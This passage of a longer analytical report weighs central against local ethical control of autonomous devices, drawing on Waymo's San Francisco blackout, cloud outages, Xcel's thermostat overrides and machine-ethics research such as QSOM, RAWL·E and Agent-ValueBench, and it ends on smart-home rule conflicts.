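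A company can also reduce the number of cars that might request remote help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer taxis available, calls in more staff or moves work to another centre. Waymo did something similar by suspending its service, but by then requests had been building up for nearly an hour.

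About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, and one of the city's supervisors, Bilal Mahmood, asked how the company could justify relying on them in an emergency. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla, a competitor, used the blackout to argue for its own American staff. Distance explains little of the jam, because a message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and the overseas centres and 150 for the American ones, a difference of a fifth of a second per round trip. Staff abroad might know less about local roads, but that would affect the quality of their answers more than the length of the queue.

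Waymo said in its letter to Markey that a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. During the blackout, though, some cars that were still in contact stood at junctions. It seems that a lost connection triggered the fallback but a long wait for a response did not. A time limit on waiting would fix this, but it would not settle when a car should ask for help.

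### What regulators and critics wanted

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, rejected the idea that the outage was too unusual to plan for. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials. In a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, he said regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. He and Cummings favoured extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. The longest wait in the queue grows with the number of cars that might send requests at the same time, which supports their proposal.

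Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues requiring new rules, since its cars had handled the vast majority of situations successfully. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars can usually manage a dark signal. They provide little evidence about an evening when the exceptions all come at once, and an average over the whole day doesn't show how the cars performed in that hour.

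Outsiders can't easily check how much spare capacity Waymo has. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars there were for each remote operator, or when capacity would increase. Waymo had at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential too, but then released it. Senator Edward J. Markey's office put similar questions to seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Without that figure, a regulator cannot work out how many cars a given number of staff can support.

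California has since tightened its rules. A 2024 state law gave companies until July 2026 to set up a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced rules that set the same time limit and let local emergency officials send electronic orders to clear vehicles from an area. The limit addresses delays like the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but it does not apply to questions from the cars themselves.

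On 4 July 2026, San Francisco had another traffic jam after a fireworks display drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. Robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, and some ran out of battery while idling, as Trock describes in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). Tow trucks could not get through, and some removals took three to four hours. No report lists overloaded remote staff as a cause this time, so the changes made after the blackout may have worked without helping here. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adapt their service during emergencies, share live data with the city and prove through testing that their cars can handle large events, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

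A state bill, SB 1246, would go further by limiting how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Conklin's *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) reports that the bill was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly on 19 August 2026. Such a limit would cap the longest wait for help. With 3,000 cars and 70 staff, each operator has about 43 cars, so if the whole fleet requested help at once, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. With ten cars per operator, it would wait five minutes. A company could reasonably object that its whole fleet will almost never need help at the same time, and that it shares staff nationally so that operators can be shifted to whichever city needs them.

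### The choice when the connection fails

By Waymo's account, the cars could still reach the centre during the blackout. In a network partition they could not, and no software can then give every device both a prompt answer and an up-to-date one. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved a precise version of this in 2002. Their result is known as the CAP theorem, after three properties that a system storing shared data might have:

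- Consistency: anyone who reads the data gets the latest value, as if there were only one copy.
- Availability: every working machine that receives a request eventually answers it.
- Partition tolerance: the system keeps its guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

Gilbert and Lynch showed that no system can have all three. The fire door can illustrate their proof. The hub and the door each hold a copy of an instruction, which at first is "open on request". The fire cuts the cable between them. People crowd into the stairwell, so a fire officer changes the instruction at the hub to "stay shut", and the hub accepts the change because it has to answer requests too. Someone in the corridor then asks the door to open. The door has received the same messages as it would have if the officer had changed nothing, so it must respond the same way and open, which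 contradicts the latest instruction. If the door instead waits for a message from the hub, it may wait for ever, and it is no longer available. Better programming cannot help, because the door has no information that would show whether the instruction has changed.

A slow network can cause the same problem. Gilbert and Lynch also considered devices without clocks, whose messages can take any length of time to arrive. Such a device cannot tell a lost message from a late one, so it faces the same choice even if every message eventually arrives. Real devices have clocks and can stop waiting after a set time, so a system can stay consistent while messages get through and accept out-of-date answers only when they don't.

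The theorem is about copies of data, so it applies literally to a norm or permission that a device stores and the centre might change while the device is cut off. It causes no difficulty for a norm that nobody changes. A door programmed to minimize expected deaths can keep applying that norm without a network, although it may stop receiving the count of people on the stairs.

Beyond stored data, the theorem is only an analogy. A database machine that waits has given no answer, but a fire door that waits stays shut, which is one of the two possible answers and may kill the person in the corridor. A car also has options that the theorem leaves out, such as pulling over, which would be compatible with most of the instructions it might have missed. Consistency has no moral value by itself, because it may be right for a door to act against a bad instruction from the hub.

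The theorem also does not help anyone choose which property to give up. The choice depends on which mistake is worse. A lock on a cabinet of dangerous drugs should probably stay shut until it can confirm a request, while a door that is someone's only way out of a fire should probably open.

Defenders of central control can reply that partitions are rare and that a second network makes them rarer. The hub can also issue instructions that expire. If it renews the door's instruction every minute and each instruction lasts two minutes, the door never acts on one that is more than two minutes old. Once the instruction expires, though, the door still needs a fallback rule for whether to wait or act.

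### Dependence on a remote service

Household devices often rely on data centres for tasks that need no distant information. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted services around the world for much of the day. Amazon traced the fault to automated software in northern Virginia that had left one of its databases without a working network address. Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had problems, as did Eight Sleep beds, which heat or cool the sleeper. Some owners could not change the temperature even though they were in the same room as the bed and its heater.

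Most of this was inconvenience, but a lock or medical device built the same way could do serious harm. The language models that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested as home controllers would have had the same weakness, because an online provider ran them.

Eight Sleep responded within days with a backup mode that lets a phone control the bed over Bluetooth. A backup like this is probably the best remedy when a device already has everything it needs to act. It works less well for a device that depends on information from elsewhere, such as a door that needs data about the stairwell.

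The other usual reply is redundancy. Waymo has four remote assistance centres, two in the United States and two in the Philippines, and if one goes down its work moves automatically to the others. As a hypothetical example, suppose two centres are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if they also share a component, such as a login service, that fails 0.1% of the time, that component alone stops both centres for almost nine hours a year. Adding a third centre that uses the same component would help very little. The Amazon fault was of this kind, because many companies that looked independent relied on the same database.

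The San Francisco blackout caused a milder version of the problem. The power cut also hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company began calling cars back at about 3 p.m., two hours before the queue formed. The same outage disrupted the company's operations and increased the demand on its staff.

### What the centre does not know about each home

In August 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado could not change their own thermostats. They had joined a scheme run by the electricity company Xcel Energy, which paid them a small amount in return for some control over their air conditioning. On a hot day when a power plant had failed, Xcel raised the temperature settings to reduce demand. Customers could normally override such a change, but Xcel had declared an emergency and the override did not work. Some people spent hours in homes much warmer than they wanted.

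Xcel, unlike the households, knew how close the grid was to running short, but it did not know who was in each home. One home might have had a newborn baby or an elderly person with heart trouble, while the house next door was empty. The same setting would be trivial in one and dangerous in the other, and a central controller that has only temperature readings treats them alike. The fairness claimed for central control in the previous section depends on whether the controller can tell which cases really are similar.

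Xcel's defence was that customers had volunteered, had been paid, and were helping to keep the supply reliable for everyone. This is a fair answer to an adult customer who disliked being warm, but a weaker one to a guest or a child, who had agreed to nothing. Customers who had always been able to override the setting also may not have expected to lose that ability.

An opt-out for people at medical risk would only slightly reduce the power saved. If each air conditioner drew 1 kilowatt less on average, which is an assumed figure, the scheme saved 22 megawatts, and exempting one home in twenty would have reduced that by 1.1 megawatts. Some people would falsely claim an exemption, as the teenager in the marijuana example might, but the scheme could still work with a good deal of cheating, so Xcel would not need to investigate every claim. An unrestricted override is harder to defend, because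 people are most likely to use it on the hottest days, when the grid most needs the reduction.

### One mistake or one break-in that reaches every device

The earlier account of Waymo's freeway recall in November 2026 described one company's ability to correct every car at once as an advantage. But Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, after some drove into active freeway construction zones on 18 May, to stop it happening again. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars still entered the same construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, in November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into places where people were working when it imposed the freeway ban.

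Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same situation. Three cars in one closure fits that pattern but does not prove it, because three human drivers could also miss the same badly placed sign. Devices with the same faulty rule on board can fail together even without central control. The first correction went to the whole fleet and did not end the problem, so sending a fix to every car does not ensure that it works. Updating the whole fleet together also leaves no cars on the old version to show whether the new one is better.

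Remote staff can also introduce mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this case to dispute the companies' assurance that their cars would reject dangerous advice. This single case shows that the car's own check can fail. The error affected only one car, but Waymo's new blackout warning goes to every car in a region, so a false warning could make all of them more likely to proceed without asking remote staff.

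An intruder can exploit the same reach. In March 2021, hackers gained administrator access at Verkada, a company whose security cameras connect to its own remote service. They could see through about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals, schools and jails, without attacking each one individually. Unlike the researchers who attacked light bulbs by drone, described earlier, the hackers did not need to be within radio range of the devices.

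Companies reply that they limit what any one account can do. Waymo encrypts its connections, and its remote staff can use only the tools they have trained on. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely, but only from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles an hour. Such limits would restrict an intruder who took over a staff account, but they would do much less against someone who could change the cars' software, because that software enforces them.

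A company can limit the reach of ordinary mistakes by releasing an update in stages. If the update first goes to 1% of a fleet of 3,000 cars, a bad version reaches 30 of them. The trial will catch faults that show up every day, but it may miss one that appears only in a citywide blackout, unless the company includes a blackout in the test.

### Surveillance and manipulation

Even a central controller that never failed would raise the problem of power over the people who use the devices. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. Rule 13 concerns a possible future where every vehicle is connected and a central system controls them all, much as controllers manage trains and aircraft. The commission called this ethically questionable to the extent that total surveillance of road users and manipulation of the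 vehicles could not be reliably ruled out.

The rule permits central control only on a condition that is hard to meet. A system that directs every car needs to know where every car is, and anyone with access to that record could work out who visits a clinic, a mosque or a lover. Manipulation is also possible without a break-in, since the operator could send cars past shops that pay for the traffic, or a government could keep them away from a demonstration.

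Some of the remedies for the blackout increase this power. Lurie wants live data from the companies, and California's emergency officials can now order robotaxis out of an area. Both measures are reasonable responses to blocked ambulances. But an order used to clear a street for firefighters could also be used to stop robotaxis from taking people to a protest, and the cars could not detect which purpose it served.

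Defenders can answer part of this by limiting what the centre collects. To keep an ambulance route open, a city needs to know where cars have stopped, but not the passengers' names or destinations. Publishing every clearance order and the reason for it would make abuse easier to detect. The comparison with trains and aircraft helps the defenders less, because those controllers follow vehicles that carry many people on published routes, while a private car's movements are usually those of one household.

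An opt-out would give drivers more protection, but control would no longer be complete in the sense the commission meant. An opt-out would not help pedestrians, whom the connected cars' cameras would still record. It would weaken the system for everyone else, because the centre would have to direct traffic around cars it could not monitor or command.

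## Devices that each do their own ethical reasoning

A device that makes its own ethical decisions does not have to wait for a controller's answer or tell a controller where its owner is. A message between a Waymo car and the company's overseas staff takes about a quarter of a second each way, so a car moving at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres before even an instant reply could arrive, and it has to act sooner than that if a child runs into the road.

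Devices that decide locally can also keep doing so during a network partition, and they can use information that no central controller has. During the power emergency in Colorado, a thermostat with information about a newborn baby in the house could have kept the room from getting hotter. Someone would have had to enter that information, or sensors in the house would have had to detect it, so the thermostat would need more private data than an ordinary one. The data can stay in the house, which is an advantage for privacy.

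Local control also lets owners who disagree make different choices. One family may want its heating to save as much energy as possible, while another puts a grandparent's comfort first, and neither has to persuade a manufacturer or a legislature. This argument is weaker for devices that endanger outsiders, and devices set to follow different values may interfere with each other.

Researchers have designed several ways for a device to reason about ethical questions by itself. Of the three designs below, one applies written values and principles, and the other two learn from rewards. Their designers tested all three only in software, with simulated agents.

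### Principles worked out one domain at a time

Computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Anderson argue in *GenEth* (2014) that explicit principles, determined by a consensus of ethicists, should guide autonomous machines. They think each kind of machine needs principles for its own domain, such as health care or assisted driving.

The Andersons start from prima facie duties, which are binding unless another duty overrides them. Philosophers who defend such duties have usually relied on intuition to judge which one prevails in a particular case. The Andersons instead collect cases of one type of dilemma in one domain, choose those that ethicists agree on, and infer a general principle from them. Their program, GenEth, does this through a dialogue with ethicists, using inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples.

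Suppose a robot reminds patients to take their medicine. Ethicists might agree that it should accept a patient's refusal of a vitamin but alert a nurse if the patient refuses a heart drug. The program would then look for a rule about how much harm justifies overriding a refusal. That rule would not work for a fire door, which has to weigh one stranger's safety against that of others.

In the 2018 version of *GenEth*, the Andersons expect a consensus because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. In one test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or 88%. This is encouraging, but it measures how well the system reproduces ethicists' opinions, which could be wrong. The method also has few agreed judgements to draw on where ethicists are divided, as they might well be over the fire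 door.

A machine can apply such a principle without a network, but the principle comes from a small group of experts. The Andersons' approach therefore combines local application of norms with central norm-setting.

### Judging actions by written values and principles

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how a device could use several ethical principles that disagree. Their process has four stages:

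1. The agent forms beliefs about its situation and updates its desires, which are its goals.
2. It works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It rates the actions morally, using its values and moral rules.
4. It applies its ethical principles to decide which actions are right.

Rating an action's morality is separate from making the final decision because an action can be bad in general but right in particular circumstances. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan stealing an apple, which some philosophers find acceptable.

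For the moral rating, the designer links actions to values and writes rules about them. For example, giving something to a poor person supports generosity, and a rule might be that killing a human is immoral or that honesty towards a liar is "quite good". An ethical principle then marks each action as right or wrong. Under one principle in Cointe's *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (2016), an action is right if it is possible, desired and not immoral.

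Because principles can conflict, the agent also has an order of preference among them. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023), the agent first discards every action that its most preferred principle rules out. If several actions are left, it applies the next principle, and so on until one action remains.

Suppose the fire door can open fully, open for a few seconds or stay shut. It has a rescue principle, under which an action is right if it leaves nobody trapped in smoke. It also has a protection principle, under which an action is right if it keeps the smoke on the stairs below a set limit.

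| Action | Right under the rescue principle? | Right under the protection principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Open fully | Yes | No |
| Open for a few seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Stay shut | No | Yes |

The door opens for a few seconds whichever principle comes first. But if the latch is too slow for that, the door opens if rescue comes first and stays shut if protection does. Jiminy's ranking of values has the same difficulty, except that here each owner could choose a different order.

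The agent can use the same process to judge others. It checks another agent's action against its own values and principles, or against the other agent's. A door might judge that its neighbour's decision to stay shut was wrong by the door's own standards but right by the neighbour's. To make the second judgement, the door must be able to read the neighbour's values, which is one reason Cointe and colleagues want agents to represent their ethics explicitly. An agent could use these judgements to decide whom to cooperate with. The later paper *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* develops this idea by having each agent assess the others' ethical behaviour over time.

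Judging a device by its actions alone can be unfair, since it may have had a reason the observer couldn't detect. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated agents that give reasons when they break a norm. In their example, a worker named Bella doesn't wear a mask because the office is safe and masks give her eczema. If a colleague cares about health, she needs to mention only that the office is safe. In the simulation, agents that selected their reasons this way resolved more conflicts and revealed less private information.

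The whole 2016 process can run inside the device, but somebody has to supply the list of actions, the values, the moral rules, the principles and their order. Cointe and colleagues argue that keeping these parts separate makes it easier for people who are not AI specialists to configure an agent. Their test was a proof of concept in a logic programming language, using a simple scenario, so it doesn't show whether a family could configure one. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier also built the process into software agents that trade financial assets according to their stakeholders' values. Investors may be more willing than householders to write down what they want.

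### Learning to share energy

Written rules can become outdated as people's moral views change. Chaput and colleagues cite a survey of ten approaches to machine ethics in which only one could keep adapting. They designed two learning algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, to keep adapting, and tested them in a simulated neighbourhood that shares electricity.

Each home, office or school in the neighbourhood has its own agent. A local hydroelectric plant supplies energy to all the buildings, and each building also generates a little and stores it in a battery. The buildings can trade with the national grid, whose electricity causes more pollution. At each step, an agent receives 11 numbers. Eight are the same for every agent, including the hour and the amount of energy available, and three are private, such as the building's battery level. The agent then chooses six numbers, which set quantities such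 as how much energy to take from the local grid, draw from the battery, buy or sell.

An agent can't try every possible action. If it chose only how much to consume, from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours in whole numbers, it would have 1,001 options. If it also chose how much to buy, it would have about a million. QSOM reduces the problem with self-organizing maps, which are small neural networks that group similar cases. In the tested version, one map sorts situations into 144 types and another holds nine typical actions. The agent keeps a table of 1,296 estimates of long-run reward, one for each combination of situation type and action.

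To make a decision, the agent finds the type of situation closest to its readings. It is more likely to choose actions with high values, but sometimes tries others, and it adds a small random change to the action. After receiving a reward, it updates the value *Q* of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Apart from an adjustment that spreads the lesson to similar situations and actions, the rule is:

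new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (reward + γ × best *Q* in the next situation)

α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives later rewards. Chaput and colleagues found that α = 0.6 and γ = 0.9 worked best for QSOM. With these settings, if the old value is 5, the reward is 0.8 and the best value in the next situation is 6, the new value is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.9 × 6), or 5.72. If the random change produced a better result than expected, the agent also moves its stored action in that direction. QDSOM works the same way but uses maps designed to reorganize when conditions change suddenly.

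Chaput and colleagues build the ethics into the agents' rewards. For equity, they compare how equally comfort is spread across the neighbourhood with how equally it would be spread without the agent, and reward the agent for the difference. They reward it in a similar way for limiting overconsumption. Another reward is the comfort of the agent's own building. Two more combine comfort with limiting overconsumption, one through a weighted sum and the other through multiplication. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for limiting overconsumption and 0.1 for comfort. A weighted sum, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, gives it 0.74. Multiplying the scores gives it 0.09, so the agent has a much stronger incentive to avoid neglecting its residents' comfort.

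To imitate changing morals, Chaput and colleagues also altered the reward during some runs. In the harder version, agents first had to limit overconsumption. The researchers added equity to the agents' goals after 2,000 steps and comfort after 6,000.

The researchers compared their algorithms with two established methods, DDPG and MADDPG. In DDPG, each agent trains its own neural networks. MADDPG is partly central because one network receives every agent's observations, actions and rewards during training. The scores below are averages over ten runs with a year of varying energy needs. A score of 1 is nearly perfect.

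| Reward and number of buildings | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes twice, 26 buildings | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Changes twice, 100 buildings | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Overconsumption, 26 buildings | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Overconsumption, 100 buildings | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Equity, 100 buildings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

QSOM had the highest or joint highest average in 23 of the 24 combinations that Chaput and colleagues report. Its advantage over DDPG was clearest when the reward changed, which is the situation they designed it for. With 100 buildings and a fixed overconsumption reward, the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. The poor results for MADDPG show that sharing data in training does not guarantee better behaviour, but they are weak evidence against central training in general, because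 MADDPG dates from 2017 and the researchers tried only one kind of environment.

The scores also measure only how well the agents did what the designers rewarded. A neighbourhood where everyone was equally cold would get a perfect score for equity. Continual learning also carries a risk, because the agents never stop experimenting. A random change in a battery's charging is harmless, but a fire door that stayed shut as an experiment could trap people.

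Chaput and colleagues argue that local learning protects privacy, since an agent's three private readings stay with it. Their reward undermines this argument, because calculating whether one home has made the neighbourhood more equal requires data on how comfortable every home is. In the simulation, the program already has this information. A real neighbourhood would need a meter operator or some other central body to collect it and send each agent its reward. If the connection failed, the agents could still act but could no longer learn what was right.

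### Protecting whoever is worst off

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) worry that agents that learn from existing behaviour will copy its injustices. Their agents, called RAWL·E, therefore learn with the help of maximin, a principle from the political philosopher John Rawls that favours whatever makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

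The researchers simulated societies of four agents that gather berries on a grid. An agent loses health at every step, gains some by eating, and dies if its health reaches zero. It can also throw berries to another agent. In one society, short agents can pick only berries on the ground and tall agents only berries in trees. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments produce more berries than others.

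A RAWL·E agent has three parts. The first is a neural network that chooses its actions and learns from rewards. The second is an ethics module that compares the lowest well-being in the society before and after each action. The agent gains 0.4 points if it raised that minimum and loses 0.4 if it could have raised it but didn't. The third part records patterns of behaviour, such as "if my health is high, I have some berries and my neighbour is doing badly, throw a berry". When at least 90% of the society has the same pattern, which in a society of four means every agent, the program adds it to a shared list of norms.

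Woodgate and colleagues ran each society 2,000 times, for up to 50 steps per run, and compared it with a baseline society whose agents had no ethics module. The baseline agents also earned points for throwing berries. Well-being combines an agent's health with the berries it carries. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1.

| Average result | Short and tall: baseline | Short and tall: RAWL·E | Allotments: baseline | Allotments: RAWL·E |
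|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Inequality of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps before the run ended | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

On the allotments, the worst-off agent's well-being was 51% higher with RAWL·E, and total well-being rose by 16%. RAWL·E agents also used norms of throwing berries more often. Runs lasted only slightly longer, and the differences in the fewest berries eaten could be due to chance.

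The comparison is flawed because throwing a berry was relatively more attractive to RAWL·E agents even without the ethics module, which may explain some of the improvement. Throwing earned 0.5 points in both societies, but Woodgate and colleagues gave RAWL·E agents 0.8 points instead of 1 for finding or eating a berry, to stop the ethics module from simply giving them more points. The published settings also don't fit the results. An agent that starts with 5 points of health and loses 0.01 at each step would still have 4.5 after 50 steps without food, yet many runs ended early, which happens only when all the agents die.

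Maximin did not reduce total well-being in these societies, but it can greatly increase total harm in other cases. In the fire door example, the person in the corridor has a 50% chance of dying if the door stays shut. If it opens, nobody's risk is above 10%, so a device following maximin opens it however many people are on the stairs. With 100 people there, opening the door raises expected deaths from 2.5 to 10.05. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that principles can conflict or lead to results that seem wrong, and suggest that future agents use several principles.

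Each RAWL·E agent chooses its own actions, but the designers chose maximin, the definition of well-being and the size of the reward. The agents also receive an exact measure of everyone's well-being at every step. In real homes, this could reveal to the neighbours' devices who is ill. The shared list of norms records what the agents all do rather than what they ought to do, and they do not consult it when they choose an action.

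### Copying one model into every device

A manufacturer could not avoid designing rewards or principles for each product by installing the same QSOM agent in all of them, because an agent trained on 11 energy readings would not know how to respond to smoke. A language model is a better candidate for a shared ethical model, since it can read a description of almost any situation. But it needs additional software to give it instructions, connect it to tools and carry out its commands, and that software can affect which values it acts on.

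Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with software agents in *Agent-ValueBench*. They built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks, each of which brings two values into conflict without naming them. Psychologists checked the tasks, and a language model scored how far each agent's actions served each value. The full study covered 14 models and 332 aspects of value, such as care, loyalty and privacy. To isolate the effect of the software surrounding the model, Dong and colleagues ran three of the models in four agent programs.

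The same model often behaved differently in different programs. For each of 93 pairs of a model and a value, the gap is the difference between the model's highest and lowest scores across the four programs. It was more than 1 point in 74% of pairs and more than 2 points in 26%, on a measure where most scores fell between about 3 and 8. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 3.50 for purity in Claude Code, a program for writing software, and 7.03 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant.

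To correct for this, a manufacturer would need to test each combination of model and program, because the same program can affect two models in opposite ways. Codex, another coding program, lowered GPT-5.4's closed-mindedness score from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi's from 4.18 to 7.67.

Dong and colleagues also claim that changing the program matters about as much as changing to a model from a different family. Their figures do not support this well. They compare gaps between programs on single values with gaps between models' averages over many values, and averaging hides large differences. On respect for authority, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 2.09 in the same program. Some of the gaps between programs would also appear by chance, since the highest of four scores is almost always above the lowest. Even so, gaps of 3 or 4 points between programs are a good reason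 to test the complete device and not only the model.

The models also had much in common. When ranking 14 everyday values, 13 of the 14 models put privacy last or second to last, and the other put it third from last. A manufacturer that built one of these models into its cameras and speakers might therefore get devices that readily sacrifice privacy, and switching to a competitor's model might not help. Families who buy different brands may find that their devices' values differ less than they expect.

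Owners could try to change a model's priorities. Dong and colleagues gave each of three models a new ranking of five moral values. When they put the ranking in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the intended place. When they installed it as a "skill", a set of instructions built into the agent program, the average was 3.7 in the best program for each model. Skills could therefore help fit one model to different households, but whoever controls the surrounding software can also change a device's values without altering the model.

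Physical devices would probably add differences, because their sensors and abilities differ. Dong and colleagues did not test any, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### What a device can run by itself

The amount of computing that ethical reasoning needs varies widely. A fixed rule, such as unlatching when the alarm sounds, needs almost none. The 2016 judgment process could also need little for a device with few actions and principles. The device's maker could even work out the answers in advance and store them in a table, as long as the owner did not change the principles.

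QSOM is also small, with 2,934 numbers in its two maps and table, or about 12 kilobytes at four bytes each. The single-chip computers in cheap thermostats and locks typically have tens or hundreds of kilobytes of working memory, so many of them could hold a QSOM agent. The neural network that chooses a RAWL·E agent's actions would need roughly 80 kilobytes, which some of them could also hold. But Woodgate and colleagues ran their experiments on a workstation with 256 gigabytes of memory, and learning takes more computing than using what an agent has learned. The maker might therefore have to train a small device's agent centrally before shipping it.

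Language models are far larger. Qwen3 30B A3B, one of the models in Agent-ValueBench, has about 30 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 15 gigabytes, more than a million times the size of QSOM. In 2026, a car, a large robot or a well-equipped hub could have room for such a model, but a door lock or a light bulb could not. Even Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's computer had too little memory for the open models they tried.

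A smaller language model with 3 billion parameters would need about 1.5 gigabytes, but it may not share the priorities of a larger one. Qwen3 30B A3B was already unusual among the 14 models because it ranked pleasure first among ten basic values, while most of the others ranked it near the bottom. This is only one model, and its size may not explain the ranking.

Memory, speed and battery life all limit a device's ability to run a language model. A model that takes several seconds to answer on a slow processor would be no faster than querying a remote service, and running it often would drain a battery. For most household devices, the practical way to use a language model is therefore to run it on a hub that the other devices query, which makes the hub a central controller again.

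## Conflicts between devices and harms that none of them chose

Devices that each reason well can still conflict or cause harm if they share a door, a road or a power line and make no attempt to agree. Two devices can send opposite commands to the same lock. Owners can each pick the setting that suits them, and all end up less safe. Thousands of devices can follow the same sensible rule at the same moment and cause aggregate harm, which is harm that none of their actions would have caused alone.

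### Opposite commands to one lock

Suppose a smoke alarm unlocks the front door so that people can escape, and a security system locks it whenever the hall has been empty for ten minutes. During a fire at night, with the family still upstairs, the alarm unlocks the door and the security system locks it again. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) gives a door locked during a fire as an example of what conflicting smart home apps can do. A door wrongly left unlocked can let burglars in. *TAPFixer* (2024), which presents a tool for finding and repairing such faults, mentions a door that opens the moment it locks.

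Most home automations have a trigger (such as smoke), a condition (such as someone being at home), and an action. According to *TAPFixer*, one rule can interfere with any of these parts of another rule, including by changing the physical conditions in the room. If one rule turns on a heater and another opens the window when the room gets warm, turning on the heater will eventually cause the window to open, although neither rule mentions the other device. Delays cause further faults, because a delayed action can override or interrupt one that another rule has already started.

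People who live together add more conflicts. *Impact Conflict Detection of IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2024) reports that the average Australian home has 17 connected devices and 2.6 residents. Seventeen devices make 136 pairs, and residents may want different things from any one device.

*SHACR* (2026) counts the conflicts in a simulated building of 70 apartments, occupied by families, single people and elderly people. The researchers simulated the building because they found no public test set for a large one. They took the automation rules from public collections and from the official documentation of Home Assistant and Samsung's SmartThings platform. Of the 203 rules, 88 (43%) conflicted with another rule, and 39 of the 70 apartments had at least one conflict. Only 19 of the 88 rules were in physical conflicts, which run through a chain of devices as in the heater example.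 These conflicts are the hardest to notice, and the researchers consider them more consequential than the rest.

The 43% figure shows how easily published rules conflict when people combine them, but it does not measure conflicts in real homes, because the researchers chose which rules went into each simulated apartment. A conflict between two rules also does no harm until something triggers both. The simulated apartments had only about three rules each, which make three pairs that might conflict. Ten rules make 45 pairs, so an enthusiast's home could have more conflicts.

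Software can find many of these conflicts before they happen. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* describes a study of 198 official and 69 third-party SmartThings apps. The researchers then built a detector based on model checking, which searches the states a system could reach for forbidden ones, such as "fire and door locked". The detector found up to 96% of the conflicts. Another team translated apps into logical formulas and used a solver to search for contradictions. Both methods need all the rules in one place. A hub can provide this, but an alarm and a security system from different companies may have no access to each other's rules.

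Some conflicts can be resolved without a hub. The lock receives both commands, so its maker could program it to let a fire command override a security command for the next hour. The conflict between the heater and the window is harder to resolve because no single device receives both commands. Detecting a conflict also doesn't settle which rule should win. Escaping a fire clearly takes priority over preventing a burglary, but detecting that a couple prefer different bedroom temperatures doesn't settle whose preference should prevail.

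### Why drivers might want one compulsory setting

The lock conflict is a mistake that everyone in the house would want to fix. By contrast, drivers who choose ethics settings for their own cars can all get what they asked for and still be worse off.

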